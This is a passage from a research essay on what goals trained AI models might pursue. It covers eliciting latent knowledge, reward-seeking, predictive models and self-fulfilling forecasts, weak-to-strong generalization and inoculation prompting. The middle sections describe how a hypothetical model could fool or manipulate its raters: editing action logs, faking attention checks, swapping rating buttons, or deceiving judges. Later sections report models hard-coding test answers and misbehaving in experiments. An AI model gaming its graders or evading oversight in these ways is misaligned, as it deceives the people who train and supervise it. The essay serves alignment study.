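Christiano and colleagues then describe two reporters that this training could produce. They model the predictor's picture of the world and a person's picture of it as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while a person's variable for the diamond might have values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The first reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the predictor's variables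 and converts its position into the person's terms. The second, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes, it's there" | "Yes, it's there" |
| A thief leaves a convincing fake | Diamond | "No, it's gone" | "Yes, it's there" |

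The training questions contain no cases like the second row, because people would label them wrongly. On the remaining questions, the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. If a few such cases are included with the wrong label, the human simulator has a lower loss because it copies the mistakes. With a billion training questions, avoiding even one mistake would take an error rate of about one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers could manage this by finding the few examples that most favor the simulator, then discarding or rechecking them. The two losses would then be equal again, but the other reporter would still have no advantage.

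Better-informed labelers don't necessarily rule out a reporter that imitates people either. Suppose someone who knows a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software exploits one of them, then labels the result truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer who thought only of other weaknesses will miss the trick, but one that imitates a very thorough person who checks all hundred will catch it. That reporter will fail only when an attack relies on something no person understands, such as an obscure effect in the transistors that corrupts the memory. AI assistants could teach people more, and the reporter could then imitate them. Some failures would remain unless people could learn everything the predictor has learned, and explaining a discovery may take far more computing power than making it.

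The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers another remedy, based on the difference in the table's second row. The direct translator's answers vary with what really happened, so developers could favor reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, so their result doesn't show that training will usually produce the human simulator. A model can also be a human simulator without having any aim. But if a model does aim at the labels, simulating the labeler is the correct way to achieve that aim. Such a model could contain the information that the diamond was gone, and its aim would give it no reason to report this.

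### Which verdict counts

"The grader's verdict" can still mean several things. The grader gives one verdict now, might give another after thinking for a week, and might give a third after learning that the model had lied. A model that aimed at the verdict of a fully informed grader would report the missing diamond, and in practice it would behave much like a model that aims at what the developers meant.

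Carlsmith lists three further distinctions. The first is between the verdict the model will actually receive and the one it would receive if its work were selected for scoring. Only a model that wants the actual verdict has a reason to try to get its work selected. The second is between past and current graders. A model trained in 2023 might keep trying to satisfy the 2023 graders, or it might try to satisfy whoever is grading now. The third is between a real grading process and a hypothetical one, such as a panel of ideal judges. A model has an obvious reason to interfere with real graders, but it is unclear what it would do about hypothetical ones. Carlsmith finds these distinctions messy and would rather see experiments than more speculation.

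Continued training favors some of these aims over others. As Carlsmith notes, a model still trying to please the 2023 graders in 2024 would lose reward wherever the two sets of graders disagreed. By the same reasoning, a model that aimed at the fully informed verdict would lose reward whenever the actual grader was predictably wrong. Training therefore favors aiming at the verdict used in the update, even when that verdict rests on a deception.

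The verdict a model aims at need not be the first one. If Magma audits old work and corrects the scores, Cotra expects Alex to aim for the final recorded reward, after any revisions. This gives Alex a reason to avoid tricks that an audit would uncover. But one reader of Cotra's post pointed out that even a model that cares only about a short task would then have a reason to think about the distant future, because it would have a stake in who controls the records later.

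### From fooling the judge to controlling the score

Cotra describes several ways Alex might exploit gaps in Magma's security to get approval, and they satisfy different versions of the aim. Alex could edit the log of its actions before the raters read it, for instance by correcting its failed predictions in hindsight. It could send the raters what looks like a routine instruction to press "thumbs up" as an attention check. Or it could alter the website so that "thumbs down" is recorded in the database as "thumbs up".

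| What the model does | Rater thinks the work is good | Rater enters approval | Database records approval | Rater would approve if fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does good work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hides a flaw in bad work | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does bad work and edits the log | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does bad work and fakes an attention check | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does bad work and swaps the buttons | No | No | Yes | No |

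A model that aims for the rater's good opinion gains nothing from swapped buttons, since the rater still thinks the work is bad. But that aim gives it no reason to prefer hiding a flaw to editing the log, because both produce the same opinion. Hiding a flaw is ordinary grader exploitation, while editing the log interferes with the channel that carries information to the grader, so it is already close to wireheading. If nobody notices, training rewards all five rows equally.

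Cotra considers the security tricks more speculative than playing on people's biases. People would see them as blatant violations and punish them severely, and good security might make opportunities rare. But if Alex tried one and got away with it, the reward would immediately strengthen whatever had led it to try.

With enough power, a model could also manipulate the judges. Cotra considers what Alex might do if it wanted certain people to keep believing it was doing a good job. It could show them invented records of everything happening in the data center, or change their beliefs directly with drugs or cult tactics. No one would have tampered with the stored reward, and the judges would sincerely approve. But they would approve whatever Alex did, so their verdict would be no better a measure of the work than a number Alex had entered itself.

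## The view that it would aim at the process that produces the data

A model that aims to predict what some part of the world would have produced has no reason to corrupt its data, because a forged record isn't what it is trying to predict. This distinguishes it from a model that aims for a high number or a favorable verdict, which can gain by corrupting whatever supplies it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues propose using this difference. They think a powerful language model might be safest as a pure predictor. People could use it on hard problems by asking it what human researchers would write about them. Whether such a model would be harmless depends on how it represents the source of its data and whether it accounts for its predictions' effects on the world.

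### What the camera takes in

The predictor in Christiano and colleagues' vault forecasts footage from real cameras. Hubinger and colleagues treat pretraining as the same task, except that the camera is the whole process by which events in the world affect what people write and their writing becomes tokens in the dataset. To predict those tokens, a model has to represent both the process and the world, since almost anything in the world could affect what people write.

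A prompt then works as something the camera recorded. The model infers what state of the world would probably have put that text in front of the camera, then uses that to predict what text would follow. In one of the paper's examples, the observation is that Evan Hubinger is moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there was an earthquake. In both cases the model starts from an observation, which could be misleading. A prompt can give the model the observation that the camera shows a diamond in the vault, but it can't establish that the diamond is there.

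The camera's boundaries are less clear. To see whether a GPT-3.5 model regarded text from the future as something its camera might show, Hubinger and colleagues asked it to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, which suggests that it took text about the future for fiction. This evidence is weak, because the same article might fail with the date 2050 and pass with 2100, and the model accepted a story about success in the midterm elections in years without midterms. The camera might also take in prompts, and a model that pictured it that way might respond to a question by predicting what the user would have typed next.

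### Three kinds of predictor

Hubinger and colleagues compare possible models by which camera each one tracks and how it turns its predictions about that camera into an output. The predictor they hope for has a fixed, physical camera, such as a set of websites over certain years. Its predictions may allow for uncertainty about the details, but they cover only collection procedures that exist in the physical world. For each item, it outputs what that camera would most likely show next.

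A general inductor considers every computable procedure that could have generated its data, much as AIXI does with environments, without assuming where the data come from. It gives more weight to the procedures that have predicted the data well and averages their predictions of what comes next.

The agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy may sacrifice accuracy on one prediction to make later ones easier. It tracks the prompts it will receive over a long period, along with their correct continuations, and chooses a whole policy for answering them.

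These models would be hard to tell apart in ordinary pretraining. Given the faulty answer key, all of them would learn to assign 418 a probability of 4%. After training, the fixed-camera predictor would keep giving the answer keys' mixture of 408 and 418, and the general inductor would too, unless it had come to suspect that its data had a stranger source. The long-run agent might answer in whatever way kept people asking for sums and discouraged them from asking about the weather.

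The fixed-camera predictor is the benign case because it does not aim to bring anything about. It makes each prediction for its own sake, so it would not turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better. It also ignores every data stream except the one from its physical camera. It is a loss-seeker only in a loose sense, since it tracks the process that produces the data and not the training set. Its outputs would have low loss if that process were still supplying labels.

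### Data from a simulation

Someone could exploit the general inductor's openness to strange sources, a problem Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture. A powerful future AI could run many simulations of the predictor, feeding them the same data that the real one received. An inductor that considers every possible source has to give some weight to the hypothesis that its own data come from such a simulation. Under that hypothesis, the AI chooses what data come next, so it could influence the real predictor's output without direct access to it.

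Suppose the inductor gives this hypothesis a probability of 1%, and that the simulation and the physical camera have predicted all its past data equally well. The simulators then control 1% of its next prediction. Now someone prompts it with an event that has a chance of 1 in 10,000 in the physical world, such as a lucky draw from a random number generator. If simulators would be certain to stage that event, the probability of the simulation becomes

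0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99

and nearly the whole prediction depends on what the simulators would do next. A fixed-camera predictor gives the simulation no weight at the start, so no prompt can raise it.

Careful prompting can't remove the problem, because simulators can simulate whatever a prompt describes. More ordinary prompts are less likely to suggest a simulation, but they also limit what people can get the model to do. Hubinger and colleagues hope that a model might never represent the simulation hypothesis, which doesn't help it in training. However, a model that had learned a very general way of searching for explanations would find this one too, and such a model may be simpler to learn than one with a fixed camera. They conclude that developers would probably have to examine a model's internals to be confident that it was safe from capture.

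This scenario assumes a lot. The inductor has to give real weight to a bizarre hypothesis and reason about it much as probability theory prescribes, and the simulators need a motive and enormous computing power. But low training loss would not rule it out, since the inductor and the fixed-camera predictor can fit the training data equally well.

### Predicting a dangerous author

People could still be harmed by what a fixed camera might record. Hubinger and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 model write an article about the future of AI and then complete the words "This article was written by". It answered "an AI writer". As AI improves, a good predictor should give this answer more often, especially for impressive work. For example, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer.

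Suppose someone prompts the model with the title of a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated next year. The model might assign a very low probability to people finding a solution so soon, and a higher one to the author being a hostile AI trying to manipulate its readers. It would then output its best guess at what that AI would publish. As with the simulation, the less likely it is that people could have produced the text, the more probability the model gives to other authors. This could happen even if the model's training data contained no writing by such an AI, as long as its predictions accounted for the possibility of one existing.

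Developers could try to filter AI-written text out of the training data, so that the model learns a camera that sees only human writing. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Any AI text that got through would be evidence against a human-only camera, and a hostile AI could also manipulate people into writing what it wanted. They prefer to ask the model for work that people could plausibly have done, and to prompt it with a description of a world in which powerful AI is unlikely. The fixed-camera predictor's aim is benign, but its output can still be unsafe if the author it predicts is unsafe.

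### Reporting an outcome and causing it

Once people act on a model's predictions, it can lower its loss either by predicting the data more accurately or by making the process produce data that is easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which investors ask a model trained on old share prices and news to predict a stock's price a year ahead. If it predicts a decline, they sell and the price falls. A prediction that is still accurate after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point, or a self-fulfilling prophecy.

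There can be several fixed points. Suppose investors follow the model so closely that a forecast of a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that the price will fall would be correct once announced. The average loss is 0.69 nats for the 50% forecast and 0.33 for each of the others. A model that picks the forecast with the lowest expected loss will choose 10% or 90%, whether or not anyone wants the price to fall.

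A model could make this choice even if it optimized only its current prediction, so a short horizon is not enough to make a predictor safe. The predictor must also ignore the effects of its own output, a property that Hubinger and colleagues call consequence-blindness. They point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones, and a predictor without this property would favor stable, uneventful futures. In an extreme case, Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker feeds itself endless zeros.

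### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting system that is set up to be as accurate as possible but interferes with the world in unintended ways. The forum post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* picks out two of its problems. The machine's predictions shape events, as when stocks rise because it predicts they will or many people vote according to its predictions. It also nudges the world toward becoming more predictable. In the story, an engineer explains that the machine doesn't really separate its prediction from the event it predicts. A mathematician adds that its training might never settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy and could keep cycling instead.

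Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that such a machine would look for self-fulfilling predictions by default. Learning algorithms treat data about themselves like any other data, so the machine's model of the world might include a device that makes forecasts without identifying that device as itself. The machine also can't base a prediction on that same prediction, because it hasn't finished making it. If it tried to simulate itself, the simulation would contain another simulation, and so on forever. Maxwell thought this would make the machine useless but not necessarily dangerous, and that a better design would fall back on a rough outside view of itself.

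Hubinger disagreed in the comments. He argued that training favors simple models, and that a model with separate machinery for making predictions and for representing the predictor would hold the same information twice. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both, and would then recognize its own predictions as part of the world. Maxwell compared this to expecting a file-compression program to be unusually good at compressing its own source code. But a person writes a compression program's method, whereas a neural network learns its way of predicting and stores it in the same weights as its knowledge of the world. Hubinger's claim about which model would be simpler therefore seems sound, but it doesn't show that the model would use its self-knowledge to choose convenient predictions.

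Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced much of the disagreement to the method of training. If developers train a model on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, its predictions can't affect the outcomes, and Finnveden agreed that it probably wouldn't learn to look for fixed points. If they instead have it forecast the real future and train it on what happens, models that find self-fulfilling forecasts will score better, and training will select them. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden pointed out that developers might do it while believing they were training an ordinary predictor. *Predictors as Agents* describes such a setup. Researchers train a predictor on the gap between its forecasts and what happens next, but they also consult it about whom to hire and what to study, so it can be accurate only by outputting a fixed point.

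The machine's predictions can make the world more predictable even if nothing in the system aims at that and the machine doesn't take their effects into account. In a model by Vanessa Kosoy, also from the comments, a predictor chooses between outcomes A and B in proportion to how often it expects each to happen, and treats its choice as having no effect. In fact, predicting B makes B certain, while predicting A makes A happen only 99% of the time. If the predictor chooses B in half of the rounds, B happens in 50.5% of them. If it then raises its rate to 50.5% and keeps adjusting in this way, it predicts B about 82% of the time after 100 adjustments, and the rate gradually approaches 100%.

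Maxwell accepted in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, that a belief in superpredictors could also lead to self-fulfilling prophecies. A commenter on Maxwell's first post had given a similar example. Suppose the machine has a rough outside view of itself, in which "the metal box on your desk" makes the self-fulfilling forecasts that lead to the most paperclips. When a question depends on what the box will say, the machine works out which forecast fits that description and gives it as its own answer, which turns out to be correct.

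### The intensive-care unit

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which no forecast can be self-fulfilling, because announcing any number makes it wrong. A hypothetical intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For a certain type of patient, the true risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the predictor announces 70% or less, 90% of these patients die. If it announces more than 70%, 20% die.

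Some wrong numbers cost less than others, however. If the predictor announces exactly 70%, the patients get no extra care, and the average loss is

−0.9 × log 0.7 − 0.1 × log 0.3 ≈ 0.44 nats

If it announces 90%, they get the care, and the average loss is

−0.2 × log 0.9 − 0.8 × log 0.1 ≈ 1.86 nats

| Announced risk | Extra care | Deaths per 100 patients | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90 | 1.47 |
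| Exactly 70% | No | 90 | 0.44 |
| Just above 70% | Yes | 20 | 1.03 |
| 90% | Yes | 20 | 1.86 |

A predictor that takes its influence into account and seeks the lowest loss will output exactly 70%, the closest it can get to the true risk of an untreated patient without triggering the treatment. Its goal doesn't include whether patients live or die, but this prediction leads to the highest mortality the unit can have.

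Hudson notes that a predictor that ignores its influence and keeps learning from the latest patients would never settle on a number. While its prediction is below 70%, most patients die and training pushes the prediction up. Once it passes 70%, most patients live and training pushes it down again. With small training steps, the prediction would hover around 70%, and about 70 in every 100 patients would die. Retraining on new outcomes is therefore much worse than always giving the care, though better than having a predictor that deliberately minimizes its loss.

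The unit could instead ask for two predictions, the risk with extra care and the risk without it. This removes the contradiction, because both numbers can be true. But the unit can check only the prediction for the treatment it chooses. If the predictor reports the true risks, 20% with care and 90% without, patients get the care and the predictor's average loss is 0.50. If it reports 95% with care and 90% without, the care looks harmful and the unit withholds it. The false 95% is then never checked, and the predictor's average loss is only 0.33.

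Hudson proposes using two predictors and scoring each by how much it outperforms the other. Withholding care makes the outcome easier for both to predict, which gives neither an advantage. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can make honest predictions optimal while letting the decision-maker always take the best action. A predictor that takes its influence into account is therefore unlikely to be honest in this way by accident.

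Hudson tested the idea on small networks in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Networks trained without competition became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because they steered it toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training. Networks trained with competition kept improving on both measures. But to produce the manipulation, Hudson made the training calculation include each prediction's effect on the decision, which ordinary training leaves out.

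### Why a fixed dataset supplies no such incentive

Suppose the hospital instead trains its predictor on the records of 1,000 patients of this type from before it introduced the rule. None of them had extra care, and 900 died. Predicting a 90% chance of death gives an average loss of 0.33 nats on these records, while predicting 70% gives 0.44. The accurate prediction now has the lower loss, because no prediction can change what happened to these patients. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if the weights changed and the labels stayed the same, so it doesn't account for what a doctor might do after reading the output.

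When the hospital starts using this predictor, the predictor announces 90%, the patients get extra care, and 80% of them survive. Its loss on these patients rises to 1.86 nats, much worse than the manipulative predictor's 0.44. The hospital would be wrong to judge the two by their accuracy after deployment.

But a fixed dataset doesn't guarantee that the model will keep predicting outcomes without trying to influence them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that its predictions never influenced its training data, so training neither rewarded nor penalized taking such influence into account. Its behavior after deployment depends on how it generalizes, and the training text contains many examples of people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts. Hudson lists this kind of generalization as one route to manipulative prediction. Another is a model that searches for the prediction with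 the highest expected score, and a third is selection by something other than gradient descent, such as economic competition between predictors. A hospital would be selecting in this third way if it kept whichever predictor had the best record after deployment.

The protection also weakens when developers add new data. Records made after the hospital introduced the rule would show the effects of earlier predictions. If the hospital repeatedly retrained the predictor on those records, its predictions could start to hover around 70%.

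Hubinger and colleagues consider asking the model about a situation in which its prediction has no effect. People could commit to leaving a forecast unread whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, and ask the model what would happen in that case. For the intensive-care patients, the right answer would be 90%, and the unit could use it to decide who needs help. The method is less reliable if there are other powerful predictors, because they might anticipate the unread forecast and people might act on their predictions. The model's answer might also allow for the possibility that someone had tampered with the random number generator.

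### Easily predicted stand-ins for people

A model trained to predict might also come to want things that make prediction easy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, raised this possibility in a 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, published as *Full Transcript*. Humans evolved to want foods such as honey and fatty meat, which helped their ancestors survive, but they like ice cream even more, although it didn't exist at the time. Yudkowsky's "wild guess" was that a model trained very hard to predict people might similarly come to like "tiny little pseudo things" that fit its definition of a human but are much easier to predict.

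Such a model would no longer aim at the process that produced its data. The difference wouldn't show in pretraining, because the model would only be predicting text from the real world and couldn't replace the people who wrote it. If it later gained enough power, it might prefer a world where stand-ins had replaced people.

One reply is that human brains also learn by predicting what their eyes will see next, yet people rarely value predictability for its own sake. If they did, they would find sitting in a dark room very appealing. The comparison is imperfect, because people in a noisy, crowded room often do wish less was going on, and someone whose unpredictable surroundings have often led to bad experiences may come to dislike unpredictability itself. Human brains also learn from food, pain and company, any of which could outweigh a taste for the predictable, while pretraining rewards only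 prediction. And Yudkowsky was suggesting that a model might like certain easily predicted things, which it could do without valuing accurate prediction itself. The human example still counts against assuming that training a system to predict will by itself make it want a predictable world.

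## The view that it would aim at what the developers meant

The loss calculation doesn't include the developers' intent, so a model could aim at that intent only through its own understanding of people. The case for this view therefore starts with how much a pretrained model already understands. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some sense of whether the code does what the user asked. Training then only has to draw out what the model knows. Developers also write descriptions of how they want their models to behave. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that such documents, combined with what a model has learned from imitating people, could make the intended aim especially prominent to it.

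Such a model could treat its score as evidence of what the developers wanted. It would then have no reason to tamper with the score, because that would make it less reliable evidence.

### Reward as evidence

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026), a philosophy talk mainly about human and animal motivation, gives a formal version of this idea. In standard reinforcement learning, reward updates the agent's estimates and is also what the agent is supposed to maximize. De Font-Reaulx separates these roles. A hidden quantity determines what is valuable to the agent, and the reward is an observation that helps the agent estimate it. Similarly, people use the light that reaches their eyes to judge how far away an object is, but the judgment is about the object.

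In the simplest case,

observed reward = true value + error

where the error averages zero and is unrelated to the true value. Suppose an agent has revised a report and doesn't know whether the revision is an improvement. Its true value, compared with the old version, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and so does the error. The agent's best estimate of the true value is then half the observed reward, so a score of 2 leads to an estimate of 1. If the agent secretly adds 3 to the score, it reads 5, subtracts the 3 and still arrives at 1. If it overwrites the score with 10, the number no longer depends on the revision, and the estimate goes back to 0. Neither trick makes the report any better.

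Overwriting the score also removes information the agent could use. With unaltered scores, the agent can keep the revision when the score is positive and the old version when it is negative, which gains 0.28 on average. Without them, it has to guess and gains nothing on average. An agent that wants the true value therefore does best by leaving the channel alone, though one that wanted a high observed reward would still prefer the 10.

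De Font-Reaulx compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause. The agent would likewise have to know that it had tampered, or it might mistake the false score for good news. The argument also starts from an agent that already cares about the hidden quantity, and it does not show that training would produce one.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a robot play a game in which both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, but only the person knows what that function is. The robot learns about it from what the person does, and the person has a reason to act in ways that teach the robot. The robot would gain nothing by forcing the person's choices, because a forced choice reveals nothing about what the person wants.

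### Errors that do not average out

More data reduces random error but not consistent bias. If an agent averages 100 independent scores, the typical random error is a tenth as large as in a single score. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose true value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar, so more meals won't lead it to the right estimate.

An agent could try to allow for bias, but it can't work out how much to allow from the scores alone. Suppose raters prefer flattering answers. The developers may want flattery, or they may not want it and their raters fall for it anyway. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so if the agent starts out thinking the second explanation is nine times as likely, it will still think so after a million ratings. It needs other evidence, such as the developers' written statements or general knowledge about people. An agent that never considers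 the second explanation will conclude that flattery is part of what the developers want.

### Strong students of weak teachers

Burns and colleagues tested whether a capable model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels learns the labels or the task behind them. They wanted an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was

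performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that does no better than its teacher recovers none of it. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family.

| Task | What the student had to do | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
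| 22 language benchmarks | Choose between two labels | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Find the best first move | Near zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were closer in size |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Predict which answer people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

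Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, which is encouraging for this view. But they did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task closest to working out what developers want.

The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes, although larger students copied fewer. To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a student for being confident in its own answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. This raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher was paired with the strongest student.

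In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error while keeping the labels equally accurate. When the teacher used only some of the features available to the student, the student could easily reproduce the teacher's mistakes and improved little on it. When they instead flipped correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to the labels of an easily copied teacher. The student ended up about as accurate as that teacher had been before they added the errors, because it filtered out the random errors but kept the teacher's own mistakes.

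Human errors may be easier for future models to copy than small models' errors were for these students, because future models will have been trained on so much human writing. The students' pretraining text also contained many examples of people doing similar tasks well. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that both differences could make their results too optimistic. A good result also doesn't show that a student had any aim. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains the effect with a simple mathematical model in which the strong network has already learned the relevant features in pretraining, and the weak labels only bring them out.

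### More training and better methods

The hopeful result depends partly on stopping early. When the gap between teacher and student was large, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy rise and then fall before the student had gone through the data once. They reasoned that with unlimited data the student would imitate its teacher perfectly and so do no better than it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns, on theoretical grounds, against training too long on weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) favors an intermediate number of weak labels and cites large-scale experiments in which adding more eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

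Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the strong model becomes confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots. One response is to discard unreliable labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor that uses the teacher's internal activity to estimate which of the teacher's labels are correct.

The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents working in parallel reached 97% within five days. Both models were small; the student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had 0.5 billion. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production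 training system, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

To reach 97%, the agents also needed help that human supervisors of superhuman models wouldn't have. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered, a figure calculated from the correct answers. They also found shortcuts. On a mathematics dataset, for instance, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, which let them pick out correct solutions without the teacher's labels.

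### Means mistaken for ends

People can mislead a learner even when they choose sensibly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier kind of ice cream if she would rather have ice cream and chose vegetables for her health.

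A common method for learning rewards from people's choices assumes that they compare two short stretches of behavior only by how good each one is in itself. But people also consider what comes next. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do consider what comes next, and the method learns from unlimited comparisons between single steps, the reward it assigns to a situation will equal its long-run value, up to a constant.

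They show how badly this can go with a three-state example. To make it concrete, suppose a day at home is worth 0 to a traveler, a day of packing −1, and a day of holiday 100. After each holiday, she spends an average of 100 days at home before she can pack again. If she travels whenever she can, she earns 99 every 102 days, or about 0.97 a day. She chooses packing over staying home because a holiday follows.

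Suppose her assistant concludes that packing is worth 5 in itself. It calculates that traveling earns 105 every 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while packing forever earns 5 a day. So it packs forever, which has a true value of −1 a day, the worst possible result. The example is extreme because the holiday is rare and the packing can go on indefinitely, but Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in more realistic settings with the same two features.

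A language model has presumably learned why people pack. But if a reward model has made this mistake, it will still reward packing, and training will work against what the language model has learned.

### When the model equates the wanted with the rewarded

Training might leave a model's wish to help intact but change its beliefs about what helps. Alex Mallen describes this possibility in a footnote to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. A model that wants to do what its developers want gets a lower reward for declining to hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Gradient descent might then make the model want to hard-code answers, or it might make the model believe that the developers wanted hard-coded answers all along.

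Redwood Research includes the resulting model's motive in a list of possible motives. The model thinks of itself as a helpful assistant that follows instructions as intended, but it has learned in training that users want whatever earns reward. In most situations it would act like a reward-seeker. In the arithmetic example, it would answer 418 under the faulty publisher's heading and think it was being helpful.

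Unlike a reward-seeker, such a model might improve if someone convinced it that users didn't want this behavior. Convincing it could be difficult, because its history of scores would support the mistaken belief. If developers corrected the belief but kept the faulty tests, further training could bring the belief back.

### Making the instructions match the score

Developers usually try to fix this mismatch by improving the scoring. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions instead. If the tests reward hard-coded answers, developers ask for hard-coded answers during training and remove the request afterwards. The model can then both follow its instructions and score well, so training is less likely to teach it to disregard what people ask for.

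Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this by fine-tuning models on flawed examples in four settings. In one, every coding solution in the training data passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried on one small model, it solved more problems correctly after this training than before. The method also reduced a model's reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, its agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, and its toxicity in online arguments. The results could depend heavily on wording, as telling a model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

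One explanation doesn't require the model to have any aim. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted behavior less surprising, so training changes the model less overall. They trained a model on Spanish answers written in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. A prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention the unwanted behavior failed, so the prompt's meaning did matter.

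Similar results have appeared in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole almost every time while the prompt allowed it, and almost never after the permission was removed. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a larger model on coding problems with incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat also became more likely to misbehave elsewhere, for example by framing a colleague for a violation. Models trained with an inoculation prompt still cheated, but scored about as well on the tests of wider misbehavior as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from such prompts in its replication.

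They also tested stating the developers' intent in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way to find weaknesses in them. The model adopted this opinion and defended it in debates. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models without any inoculation, with combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing association of cheating with bad character. When they instead used documents to link cheating to particular ethical opinions, a new association, the later training did follow it. A model can therefore repeat and defend a statement of what developers want while that statement doesn't determine what it learns from its rewards.

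Reversing the instruction doesn't always make inoculated models behave better, as it should if they were following intent. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a model on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they asked the model its name in the format of the training questions, it almost always claimed to be Hitler with the instruction and almost never without it. It also made the claim fairly often when told never to adopt unexpected characters. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the unwanted behavior, and found that a negated prompt often still triggered it. These models seem to associate the behavior more with the prompt's wording than with what the prompt asked for.

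The association was weaker when a model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction to do so. When given the same instruction with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, an instruction to answer correctly caused no misalignment. Training on a model's own answers helped with only one of two other models.

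*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes keeping the task and telling the model how strong the evaluation is. The model is meant to learn how its behavior should change as the evaluation improves, so that it can act as a stronger evaluation would require. Only two small experiments have tested the idea.

### Whose intent, and as of when

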